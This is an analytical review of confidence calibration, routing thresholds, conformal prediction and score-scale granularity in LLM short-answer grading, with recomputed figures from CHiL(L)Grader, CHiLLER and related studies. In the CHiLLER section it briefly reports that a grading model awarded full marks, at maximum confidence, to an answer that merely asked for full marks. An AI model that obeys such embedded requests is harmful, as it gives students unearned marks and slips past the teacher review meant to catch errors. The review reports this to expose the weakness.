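A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful for routing. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in a test on reading-comprehension and general-knowledge questions. The model's stated confidence in its answers had an ECE of 0.07, but it took only eight different values over 10,705 answers and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state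 had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but separated right from wrong best of all. Rescaling can fix poor calibration, but it can't add the information a score needs to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration in CHiL(L)Grader

Raikote and colleagues report these results before and after temperature scaling:

| Collection | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.337 |
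| SciEntsBank | 0.089 | 0.084 | 1.170 |
| EngSAF | 0.097 | 0.046 | 1.816 |

Raikote and colleagues treat an ECE below 0.1 as acceptable, which SciEntsBank and EngSAF met without scaling. The change on SciEntsBank is too small to be meaningful. The improvement on DAMI is large, though the remaining 0.094 is not far above the 0.06 that chance alone might produce on a set of that size. They don't state whether they computed these errors on the answers they used to fit the temperature. If they did, the errors after scaling are somewhat too low.

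DAMI was underconfident on the calibration answers, since its temperature of 0.337 raises confidence. Raikote and colleagues nevertheless cite its high ECE as an example when they write that fine-tuned models are heavily overconfident, with a confidence near 0.99 even for wrong marks. They acknowledge the underconfidence a few sentences later, where they call DAMI's confidence conservative.

Such strong underconfidence is hard to reconcile with the test results. On 89 test answers to familiar questions, the model matched the teacher's mark 42 percent of the time. If it had been underconfident by 0.27 on these answers, its average confidence would have been about 0.15, close to the 0.09 of a blind guess among the eleven possible marks on a 10-mark question. The calibration answers were probably much easier for the model than the test answers, possibly because it had already trained on them.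 DAMI's totals add up only if the sets overlap, so this can't be ruled out.

A temperature fitted on easy answers makes the model overconfident on hard ones. This happened in *CHiLLER*, a follow-up system by four of the same researchers, where a temperature fitted on earlier years of the same data-mining course made the model overconfident on the 2025 exam.

### Thresholds and the claim to be first

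If confidence is calibrated, each score accepted at a threshold of 0.8 has at least an 80 percent chance of being right, while a threshold of 0.4 lets through some scores that are more likely wrong than right. Confidence does not reflect how wrong a score might be. A model that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 out of 10 has the same confidence as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 8.

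Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, start instead from the error that a school will tolerate. They fine-tune a BERT classifier, score a set of development answers with it, and assume that people mark every answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. They then choose the threshold that lets the model mark the most answers while the typical error of all the final marks, human and machine, stays under the school's limit. They tested this on the ten ASAP short-answer questions and 17 questions from a Japanese exam company. In most settings the error on new answers stayed close to the chosen limit.

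The study compared three sources of confidence: the classifier's own probability; a "trust score", which measures whether an answer lies closer to training answers with the predicted score than to those with any other score; and a regression model that estimates its own uncertainty. None was clearly better than the others. On questions where human markers agreed less with one another, the program accepted only half as many answers at the strictest limit. The method assumes that human markers make no mistakes, which is least realistic on those questions.

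Funayama and colleagues did something very similar to CHiL(L)Grader four years earlier, though Raikote and colleagues claim that theirs is the first grading system to build calibrated confidence into a workflow with human graders. Funayama and colleagues also claimed to be first. A 2020 paper by Funayama and others had already used confidence to filter out unreliable scores and so avoid serious errors. Raikote and colleagues cite neither paper. Retraining on selected human marks also has a precedent in a 2016 study of short-answer scoring, which Funayama and colleagues mention.

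CHiL(L)Grader combines these steps in a new way, with a generative model and temperature scaling. Funayama and colleagues used the classifier's probabilities without rescaling them, but choosing the threshold on scored answers serves much the same purpose. CHiL(L)Grader could fairly be called the first system to combine temperature scaling, routing and repeated retraining for short answers, but only if no earlier system that did so turns up.

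### The 46 accepted answers on DAMI

The best-known result of CHiL(L)Grader comes from the second half of the DAMI test set, which has 131 answers. After one round of retraining, and with a threshold of 0.4, the program accepted 35.1 percent of them, or 46 answers. Raikote and colleagues give percentages for the accepted answers, the rejected answers and the two types of question. Together these fix the following counts:

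| | Accepted | Sent to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 46 | 85 |
| QWK | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Average error in marks | 0.70 | 2.17 |
| Same mark as the teacher | 21 | 16 |
| Within one mark | 41 | 38 |
| Answers to new questions | 8 | 34 |

The confidence separates better marks from worse ones. By Fisher's z, the 95 percent interval is 0.80 to 0.93 for the accepted answers and 0.36 to 0.67 for the rest, so the two don't overlap. The first interval starts at 0.80, the level that Raikote and colleagues call expert quality. Both figures pool the three mark scales, as the earlier DAMI figures do.

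The scorer looks less accurate from the counts of matching marks than from its QWK of 0.882. Fewer than half of the accepted marks matched the teacher's, as expected with a threshold of 0.4, and five were off by two marks or more. If teachers had marked the other 85 answers without error, 25 of the 131 final marks would still have been wrong.

The gate also accepted 38 of 89 answers to questions the model had trained on but only 8 of 42 answers to new ones. This is sensible for a gate, but it means the 0.882 is very weak evidence about new questions.

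### Selection and retraining

Raikote and colleagues attribute much of the result to the retraining. They report that one round raised QWK on this half of the test set from 0.458 to 0.882, but they leave it unclear whether the two figures cover the same answers. Their breakdown by type of question covers all 131 answers, accepted or not:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| QWK, 89 answers to familiar questions | 0.705 | 0.719 |
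| Same mark as the teacher, familiar questions | 37 | 27 |
| QWK, 42 answers to new questions | 0.365 | 0.474 |
| Average error in marks, all 131 answers | 1.71 | 1.65 |

Agreement on familiar questions barely changed, and the model matched the teacher's exact mark less often than before. The rise on new questions could easily be due to chance, since it rests on 42 answers. Most of the jump to 0.882 must therefore come from leaving out the 85 answers on which the model did worst.

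Selection could do this without any retraining. In another configuration, with a threshold of 0.5, the program accepted 34 of the first 130 test answers before it had seen a single correction, and their QWK was 0.925. After retraining it accepted 23 of the next 131, with a QWK of 0.916. (The coverage figures are odd. With a threshold of 0.4, the program accepted 127 of the first 130 answers. If both runs used the same model and temperature, 93 answers had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. The runs probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention.)

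The small number of corrections also makes a large training effect unlikely. The program accepted 127 of the first 130 answers, so the teacher would have corrected only three. For each question with a correction, the program adds older examples from the three most similar training questions to a replay buffer. The buffer balances questions with different maximum marks and is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. Even with these older examples, the model may have retrained on little more than a dozen in total.

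The refitted temperature probably did more to reduce coverage, which fell from 97.7 to 35.1 percent at the same threshold. After each round, the program refits the temperature on the answers it has just accepted. The 127 accepted answers came from a real test batch on which the model was often wrong, so the new temperature would have lowered the model's confidence.

A school could not repeat this step, because fitting a temperature requires human scores and no person marks the accepted answers. Raikote and colleagues could do it because they simulated the teacher with the scores already in the dataset. In real use, a teacher would also have to mark a random sample of the accepted answers. That would use up some of the time saved, but it would show how often the accepted marks are wrong.

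Raikote and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of the replay buffer from that of the model. They call the buffer critical because Llama 3.1 8B, retrained without it, fell from a QWK of 0.863 on one batch to 0.025 on the next. But the smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.854 to −0.071 with the buffer. Only Qwen avoided such a drop, and they report no Qwen run without the buffer.

### Results on SciEntsBank and EngSAF

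Raikote and colleagues split the test sets of the other two collections into four batches and retrained after each of the first three:

| Collection and batch | Accepted | QWK, accepted answers | QWK, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank 1 | 70.1% | 0.436 | 0.000 |
| SciEntsBank 2 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank 3 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank 4 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
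| EngSAF 1 | 95.9% | 0.589 | 0.441 |
| EngSAF 2 | 92.2% | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| EngSAF 3 | 93.1% | 0.662 | 0.049 |
| EngSAF 4, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF 4, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

On SciEntsBank, agreement on the accepted answers rose, fell sharply in the third batch, and then recovered. If the batches were equally large, the drop is too big to be chance. Raikote and colleagues attribute it to a temporary shift in the data. A teacher who relied on the second batch's result would have accepted far less reliable marks in the third. The confidence scores would not have revealed the problem, since coverage went up.

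Retraining may have helped more here than on DAMI. Agreement on all SciEntsBank answers, accepted or not, rose from 0.305 in the first batch to 0.619 in the last. The batches contain different answers, though, and if they share questions, the model had already seen them after the first round. On EngSAF the same measure rose only from 0.584 to 0.623.

The last two rows come from the same batch with different thresholds, so they show the trade-off between coverage and quality more clearly than any comparison between rounds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased QWK on the accepted answers from 0.672 to 0.840 and halved the coverage. At a threshold of 0.5, the few rejected EngSAF answers had a QWK close to zero, so the program identified a small group it could hardly score at all but accepted many other answers that it scored wrongly.

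Raikote and colleagues summarise their results as automatic scoring of 35 to 65 percent of answers at a QWK of 0.80 or more, across three datasets. But in their own figures, QWK on SciEntsBank never reached 0.80, and the highest coverage listed for any result above that level is 44.6 percent. Two of the gains they print for EngSAF also don't match the figures beside them. A rise from 0.650 to 0.662 appears as −0.003, and a rise from 0.584 to 0.672 appears as 0.076.

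### A threshold fixed in advance

*CHiLLER*, from November 2026, corrects several of these weaknesses. The developers used 976 answers to 45 questions from a spring 2025 exam. They trained the model on the teacher's marks for 657 answers, fitted the temperature on another 139 human-scored answers, and fixed the threshold at 0.50 before looking at the remaining 180. The model matched the teacher's mark exactly on 134 of these and was off by two or more marks on 12.

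Their percentages give these counts for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sent to the teacher | Wrong marks caught (of 46) | Large errors caught (of 12) | Wrong marks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 19 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 29 | 11 | 17 |

At the fixed threshold, the teacher reviews 29 answers (16 percent) and catches 9 of the 12 large errors. A random selection of 29 answers would catch about two. With only 12 large errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 43 to 95 percent. Higher thresholds catch fewer wrong marks per added review. Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 adds ten reviews and catches seven more wrong marks, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 24 reviews and catches ten more.

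The program saved less marking in this test than a 16 percent review rate suggests, because the teacher first had to mark the 796 answers used for training and calibration. Including those, a person marked 825 of the 976 answers, so the program saved the marking of 151, about 15 percent. A much larger class would save more, provided the number of answers marked in advance didn't grow with it.

A teacher who receives a routed answer sees the model's proposed mark, its confidence and the words that most influenced the mark. In one demonstration the model proposed 1 out of 3 with a confidence of 0.34. This information may speed up the review, but it could also pull the teacher towards the model's mark. The evaluation used marks that teachers had given without seeing any proposal, so it did not measure this influence.

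Confidence scores can also fail to flag answers from students who try to trick the scorer. In the developers' tests, a model with too little training on the course gave full marks to an answer that was simply a request for full marks. Its confidence was at the maximum, so no threshold would have sent the answer to a teacher.

### Scoring the same answer several times

CHiL(L)Grader needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. A program can instead have a model score the same answer several times and treat agreement among the runs as confidence. If four out of five runs give a 3, the score is 3 and the confidence is 0.8.

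Several measures can turn repeated scoring runs into a confidence score, and they don't always rank answers the same way. Suppose five runs give one answer 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4, and another answer 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The most common score has 60 percent of the votes in both cases. The first answer looks more doubtful by entropy, which measures how scattered the votes are (0.95 against 0.67). But the gap between the vote shares of the two most common scores is smaller for the second answer (0.2 against 0.4), which makes the second look more doubtful instead.

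Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 such measures on 14 questions with 14 language models. Entropy ranked best on average, with the majority share close behind. These simple counts did better than methods that compare the wording of the model's explanations across runs. The best measure varied more from question to question than from model to model, so a school may have to test several on its own questions.

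The main weakness of repeated runs is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge five times whether an answer met a criterion. All five runs agreed in 89.5 percent of cases, but the models were right only about three quarters of the time, so at least one in six of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong. Kortemeyer (2026) describes the same problem in *What a difference two years make*. In an earlier study of a handwritten thermodynamics exam, the program scored each exam ten times and accepted 212 of 252 exams, mostly because the ten scores varied little. When the software had misread the handwriting, however, all ten runs could repeat the error.

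Requiring more agreement between runs raises accuracy, but it takes ten runs per answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a model label answers as correct or incorrect. Raising the required share of votes from 55 to 95 percent increased accuracy from 77.4 to 81.1 percent and reduced coverage from 98.2 to 85.6 percent. The size of both changes depended on the number of labels.

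The model can instead state its confidence as a number, which takes less computation. Studies disagree on which signal is best. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence (0.166 on average), followed by repeated runs (0.229) and token probabilities (0.235). *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers and found the lowest ECE for repeated runs (0.029), followed by stated confidence (0.051) and token probabilities (0.096).

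Part of the disagreement arises because Cong and colleagues first rescaled every signal on a tenth of the answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw values. Using raw values hurts token probabilities most, and rescaling can correct that. With Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' larger models, token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones on two of the three collections, but in Cong and colleagues' test they were the worst at this too. Both studies prompted general models, so their results may not carry over to a model like Raikote and colleagues', which was trained on scored answers and writes its mark immediately.

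Cong and colleagues also added a signal based on human scores. They grouped similar answers and checked whether people had given the answers in a group the same score. A new answer that falls into a group with mixed scores is probably ambiguous. When they combined this signal with the three from the model and set aside the 40 percent of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose from 70 to about 90 percent. The combination needs human scores for some answers to the same questions, 456 in this test.

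None of these signals yet lets a system accept many verdicts when the error limit is strict. If no more than 5 percent of the accepted verdicts may be wrong, the best run in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study could accept verdicts on only 19.5 percent of answers.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible scores instead of one score with a confidence. The set is large when the model is unsure. Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied the method to essays, with sets that should contain the human score 90 percent of the time. It works in three steps:

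1. For each calibration essay, the program computes 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the human score. A large value means that the human score surprised the model.
2. It sorts these values and picks the one that about 90 percent of them don't exceed. With 19 calibration essays, this is the 18th smallest.
3. For a new essay, it puts every score into the set whose 1 − p is no larger than this value.

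If the value is 0.85, the set contains every score with a probability of at least 0.15. For the invented 10-mark answer, the raw probabilities give the set {8, 9, 10}. A program might accept an answer when its set contains a single score and otherwise send the answer to a person.

Karim and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on three essay collections. Llama 3 8B had these results:

| Collection | Possible scores | Sets with the human score | Average set size |
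|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, essay set 1 | 11 | 91% | 2.81 |
| TOEFL11 | 3 | 89% | 1.29 |
| Cambridge-FCE | 3 | 88% | 1.74 |

They write that the results are within one percentage point of the 90 percent target on every collection, but on Cambridge-FCE the figures were 88 percent for Llama and 95 percent for their other model, Qwen 2.5 3B.

On TOEFL11, at least 71 percent of the sets contained a single score, assuming that none was empty. The ASAP sets averaged almost three scores, so a person would probably have to look at most of those essays. Sets can reach the target even when the model scores badly, because they grow larger. Llama's QWK on Cambridge-FCE was only 0.28.

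The 90 percent also applies to all essays together, but a school that accepts single-score sets needs to know how often those sets are right. Suppose that 60 of 100 essays get a single score and 40 get several. If the ten sets that do not contain the human score are all among the 60, only 83 percent of the accepted scores are right. Related methods, which Alves and Vermeersch review, set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit. An ordinary threshold chosen on validation data does not guarantee this.

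The average can also hide poor results for rare scores. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on 15 datasets outside education, such as credit records and medical data. Prediction sets that met the overall target sometimes contained the correct label for less than 1 percent of cases in the rarer class. Computing a separate cut-off for each class raised this share by 61.7 percentage points on average. An exam in which few students get full marks could have the same problem, and computing separate cut-offs would require enough calibration answers at every mark.

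All these guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that the new answers and the calibration answers are like random draws from the same pool. Karim and colleagues met it by randomly splitting one pool of essays into calibration and test sets. They warn that new topics or a different group of candidates could weaken the guarantee. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of the assumption as very common and develops ways to estimate how much they weaken the guarantee, using unlabeled new data. A new exam question violates the assumption, and another year of the same course may too, as *CHiLLER* found with its temperature.

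## What happens when a fine scale is collapsed into fewer classes

If a model's score for an answer varies between 7 and 8 out of 10, a school might decide that the difference doesn't matter and grade answers only as wrong, partly right or right. Merging score levels in this way should make scoring easier and leave fewer doubtful answers for the teacher. Studies disagree on whether it does, partly because some merge the scores a model has already given and others train the model on merged labels.

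### Higher agreement with fewer labels

Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5, in a version with 72 billion weights, score SciEntsBank answers with all five labels and also simply as correct or incorrect. The last two rows below come from their voting test at its strictest setting, at which all ten runs had to agree:

| | Two labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without voting | 76% | 57% |
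| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Agreement expected by chance (implied by the two rows above) | 51% | 35% |
| Coverage when all ten runs agree | 85.6% | 54% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 81.1% | 64.1% |

The two-label task looks better in every respect. With five labels, the ten runs have more ways to disagree, so the voting rule sends almost half of the answers to a person. Even when all ten runs agree on one of the five labels, that label is wrong more than a third of the time.

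Part of this gain is arithmetic, because a guess is right more often with two labels than with five. Kappa corrects for guessing, but in the example of 60 answers above it also rose as the scale got shorter, although the scorer had not changed. Merging labels also removes some mistakes. Deng and colleagues found that the model often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct", which is no longer a mistake with two labels because both count as incorrect. The most common confusion, between partially correct and correct answers, remains. Deng and colleagues don't compare the model's two-label verdicts with its five-label verdicts merged into two, which would show whether it judges better when it has fewer labels to choose from. The five labels are also not steps on a scale, so the result is only indirect evidence about shortening a scale of marks.

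Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, merged scores after the model had given them. They took 996 SciEntsBank answers and had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score each one from 0 to 4 on five aspects, such as whether it contained the necessary concepts and whether it contradicted the reference answer. They averaged the aspects and counted an answer as correct if the average was at least 3.0. The average scores by official label were:

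| Official label | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.18 | 3.13 | 2.92 |
| Partially correct | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| Irrelevant | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Contradictory | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Non-domain | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

With the cut at 3.0, GPT reached an accuracy of 84.5 percent and a kappa of 0.589. Its precision and recall imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so calling every answer incorrect would already have given an accuracy of about 75 percent.

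The effect of the cut is clearest in Qianwen's results. Qianwen marked more strictly than the other models, and its average score for correct answers fell just below the cut of 3.0. It recognised only half of the correct answers, against 69 percent for GPT. Yet the two models ranked answers almost equally well. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 87 percent of the time with Qianwen and 91 percent with GPT. A lower cut for Qianwen would have recovered many of the correct answers it missed, and Zhao and Li could have made that change only because they still had the finer scores.

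### The three-class experiment on DAMI

Raikote and colleagues report the opposite result. In an appendix to *CHiL(L)Grader*, they mapped the 5-, 8- and 10-mark scales of the data-mining answers onto three classes, trained the model again on the new labels, and ran the whole routine of routing and retraining:

| | Original marks | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| QWK on validation answers | 0.826 | 0.768 |
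| QWK on test answers | 0.705 | 0.430 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Accepted, out of 131 answers | 46 (35.1%) | 6 (4.6%) |
| QWK on accepted answers | 0.882 | 0.519 |

Raikote and colleagues argue that merging creates borderline answers. For example, marks of 3/5 and 4/5 both become class 1, and they say such answers look consistent in training but are ambiguous in the test. They conclude that a coarser scale leaves too little information for routing. They did not test this explanation separately, and their example doesn't fit it well, because confusing 3/5 with 4/5 is no longer an error once both are in the same class. Instead, answers on either side of a cut become harder. Since 4/5 is in class 1, only full marks can be in the top class on a 5-mark question, so the model must now tell a 4 from a 5 every time.

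Suppose a teacher gives each mark from 0 to 5 to ten answers, and the marks are then collapsed into the classes 0–2, 3–4 and 5. A scorer that swaps five of the 3s with five of the 4s and gets everything else right has a QWK of 0.97 on the original marks and 1.00 on the classes. If it swaps five of the 4s with five of the 5s instead, its QWK is still 0.97 on the marks but only 0.85 on the classes. A badly placed cut can therefore lower agreement considerably even though the answers contain the same information.

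The most serious of the comparison's other problems is the threshold. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 on the original scale halved the number of accepted answers, from 46 to 23. Raikote and colleagues don't say how many would have remained at 0.8, the threshold they used for the three classes, but it could have been fewer than six. Their rule was to choose the threshold that gave the best agreement on the calibration answers while keeping coverage in a practical range, typically 35 to 65 percent. Coverage of 4.6 percent is far below that range.

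The QWK of 0.519 for the accepted answers is also almost useless as a measurement, because it comes from only six answers and its 95 percent interval, by Fisher's z, runs from −0.51 to 0.94.

Pooling probably flatters the original scale as well. The DAMI test set has 152 answers to 10-mark questions, 102 to 5-mark questions and 7 to 8-mark questions. Suppose that students earn 60 percent of the marks on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the maximum (both figures are invented), and leave out the seven 8-mark answers. A program that gives every 10-mark answer a 6 and every 5-mark answer a 3, without reading them, then has a pooled QWK of 0.41. On three classes, it puts every answer into the same class and has a QWK of zero. On the same assumptions, a scorer with a pooled QWK of 0.705 and the same averages and spread as the teachers has a QWK of about 0.60 within each scale.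 Pooling might thus account for about 0.1 of the fall from 0.705 to 0.430. (The fall itself is uncertain, because the paper gives two test figures for the original scale, a point that belongs with the gap between validation and test below.)

The low coverage may even show that the confidence gate is working as it should, since a model that agrees poorly with the teacher ought to send most answers to the teacher. After retraining, the fitted temperature was 1.969, close to the upper end of the range that Raikote and colleagues searched. A temperature that high means the model had been overconfident, and an answer then needs a raw confidence of at least 0.94 to pass a threshold of 0.8. It is less clear why the three-class model scored so badly.

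Three classes don't always cause this trouble. Markers scored EngSAF answers 0, 1 or 2 from the start, and a threshold of 0.8 still accepted almost half of the last batch with high agreement, although the temperature before retraining was also high and the training set was no larger than DAMI's. EngSAF's markers decided what earned a 1, whereas DAMI's classes came from a formula applied to marks that teachers had given for other reasons. The questions differ too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

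### Merging after prediction or before training

Suppose a model trained on a 5-mark question gives the marks from 0 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10. It can't decide between 3 and 4, and its confidence is only 0.35. A program can turn these six probabilities into three by adding them up, without any further training:

| Classes | Probabilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
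| 0, 1–4, 5 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the program would accept the answer under the first set of classes. The last set puts the model's two most probable marks in different classes, so the prediction stays almost as uncertain as before.

Merging marks into classes after prediction never lowers the confidence, because the probability of a class includes the probability of every mark in it. It also never makes a right score wrong, provided the program maps the chosen mark to its class. At a fixed temperature and threshold, coverage therefore stays the same or rises. The fall from 46 accepted answers to 6 on DAMI must come from the retraining, the refitted temperature or the higher threshold, not from the coarser scale itself.

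Retraining on merged labels, by contrast, changes what the model learns. If the teacher gave the answer above a 3, the cross-entropy loss on the original marks is −log 0.35 = 1.05, and training pushes the model to distinguish a 3 from a 4. With marks 1 to 4 merged, the loss is only −log 0.85 = 0.16, so the model learns little from this answer. In CHiL(L)Grader, the model would also learn to write "1 out of 2" for both a 3/5 and a 4/5 answer. Favero and colleagues also collapsed their essay scale before training, so their models never receive the difference between two levels in the same class, and no later adjustment can recover it.

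Whether this loss of detail matters depends on the data. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared training a network on broad labels with training it on finer ones and merging its predictions afterwards, for example by having it recognise particular animals and then counting only whether it had chosen an animal. Training on the finer labels gave higher accuracy on most of the datasets. On three datasets, a network trained on finer labels with 40 percent of the pictures was more accurate than one trained on broad labels with all the pictures.

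Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) later qualified this in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*. They grouped eight classes of images into two broad ones and trained small networks on either the eight or the two. For the networks trained on eight classes, they added up the probabilities within each broad class, as in the example above. The finer labels helped when there were few training examples for the size of the network. With many examples and a small network, training on the broad labels was better, because a network trained on the finer labels used capacity on distinctions that the task didn't need.

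The benefit of finer labels also depended on where the class boundaries fell. When Pirovano and colleagues grouped cats with dogs and cars with trucks, the two classes were easy to separate without telling a cat from a dog, so the finer labels didn't help. When they grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the network had to learn the finer distinctions anyway, and the finer labels helped consistently.

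For marking, these findings point in opposite directions. A model with seven billion weights is very large for 3,770 training answers, which favours training on the original marks. But marks are ordered, so a model doesn't need to know what separates a 4 from a 5 to make a cut between 2 and 3, which favours the merged labels. Pirovano and colleagues left the type of network behind language models for later work, so their results suggest what to test on student answers but don't predict the outcome.

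For ordinal scorers, the choice matters less in theory. The model described above, with one number per answer and learned cut points, gave probabilities of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38 to scores 0, 1 and 2. Merging 1 and 2 gives 0.82, exactly what the model gives without its upper cut point. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) describes this as a general property of such cumulative models, which still hold after neighbouring categories are merged. The partial credit model lacks this property. Testing organisations often use this model, which compares each score with the one just below it. Merging changes all its parameters, and the merged data may not fit a partial credit model.

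### What a threshold means with three classes and with eleven

A blind guess has a confidence of 0.09 on a 10-mark question, which has eleven possible marks, and 0.33 on a three-class scale. A threshold of 0.4 is more than four times chance on the first scale but barely above chance on the second. At the three-class temperature of 1.969, a raw confidence between 0.44 and 0.47 would be enough to pass 0.4. Using 0.4 for both scales would therefore have been no fairer than using 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other.

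If confidence is calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 means that at least 80% of the accepted scores should match the teacher's on either scale, but matching a class is less precise than matching a mark. With three classes, answers that deserve 6 and 8 marks out of 10 may fall in the same class. The program still has to turn the class into a mark. If it gives 2.5 to every answer in a class that covers 1 to 4, a student who deserves a 4 loses 1.5 marks even though the classification was right. Collapsing the scale therefore saves teachers time only where the school needs just the class, for instance to see which pupils need help with a topic.

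If the school needs marks, the program can instead add up the original probabilities of the chosen mark and its two neighbours. In the example, this gives 0.80 for a mark of 3 and also for a mark of 4. The program would enter a 3 or a 4 and could report an 80 percent probability of being within one mark. This measure has no fixed cuts, so no answer is borderline just because of where a cut falls.

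A program could also choose how precise to be for each answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) formalizes this idea with broad classes that combine narrower ones, and lets a classifier answer at any level or abstain. On a marking scale, the program might enter an exact mark when its confidence is high, give the teacher a range such as "3 or 4" when its confidence is moderate, and otherwise propose nothing.

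The confidence also depends on whether the probabilities are scaled before or after the marks are combined. With a temperature of 2, scaling the six probabilities and then adding up those for marks 1 to 4 gives a confidence of 0.76, while adding first and then scaling gives 0.63. A school with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the answer at 0.76 and review it at 0.63, so it should fit the temperature on whichever quantity it compares with the threshold.

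The scale also matters when a model states its confidence as a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values accounted for 78 to 92 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 on 42 percent of the questions and was right on 85 percent of those. If a grader behaved the same way, raising the confidence threshold from 95 to 96 would send another 42 percent of the answers to the teacher.

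Dai and Wang then varied the length of the confidence scale. They measured how well the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers, relative to the model's performance on the questions. GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.84 on a 0–5 scale, 0.95 on a 0–20 scale and 0.92 on a 0–100 scale. The 0–20 scale was best on average, and the 0–5 scale was worst for every model on the related measure of sensitivity. Six levels are apparently too few for a model to express its confidence, even if they are enough for marking.

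### Which scale a model judges best on

Researchers who use language models to judge the output of other models face the same choice of scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, answers to open questions and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human and average model rating, and the average difference between the two as a share of the scale:

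| Scale | Human-model agreement | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The scale from 0 to 5 did best, but this isn't evidence that fewer levels are better. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study varied the range of the scale, not how many levels it had. If a longer scale were harmful in itself, 0 to 100 should have been the worst of the three, but it came close to the best. The differences are small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0 to 100 on sentence similarity and 0 to 10 on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

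Changing the scale can change how a model judges the same work. Li and colleagues converted each model's ratings on the three scales to a common range and measured how well the ratings agreed. Agreement was almost perfect on sentence similarity but averaged only 0.74 on open-ended conversations. A teacher who moves from 10 marks to 5 therefore can't assume that a model will halve its old marks, especially on essays, where judgments are similarly open-ended.

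*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that newer models made smaller errors on finer scales, contrary to the case for short scales. Ten models rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1 to 7 range, the average error was 0.44 points on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two coarser ones.

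But the finer scales had a built-in advantage. The reference was the average of 10 or 15 human ratings, which is usually a fraction. A model that must answer in whole numbers can't match a reference of 4.4 even if it judges perfectly. If errors are roughly normal, rounding alone would raise an average error from 0.44 to about 0.50, so it could explain about half of the difference. The same would happen in a school that compares a whole-number scorer with the average of two markers.

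The choice of numbers on a scale also affects scores. Models using −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. More detailed prompts reduced the error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that the ranking of models depended on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the 7-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. A school that chooses a model by testing it on one scale may therefore choose the wrong model for marking on another.

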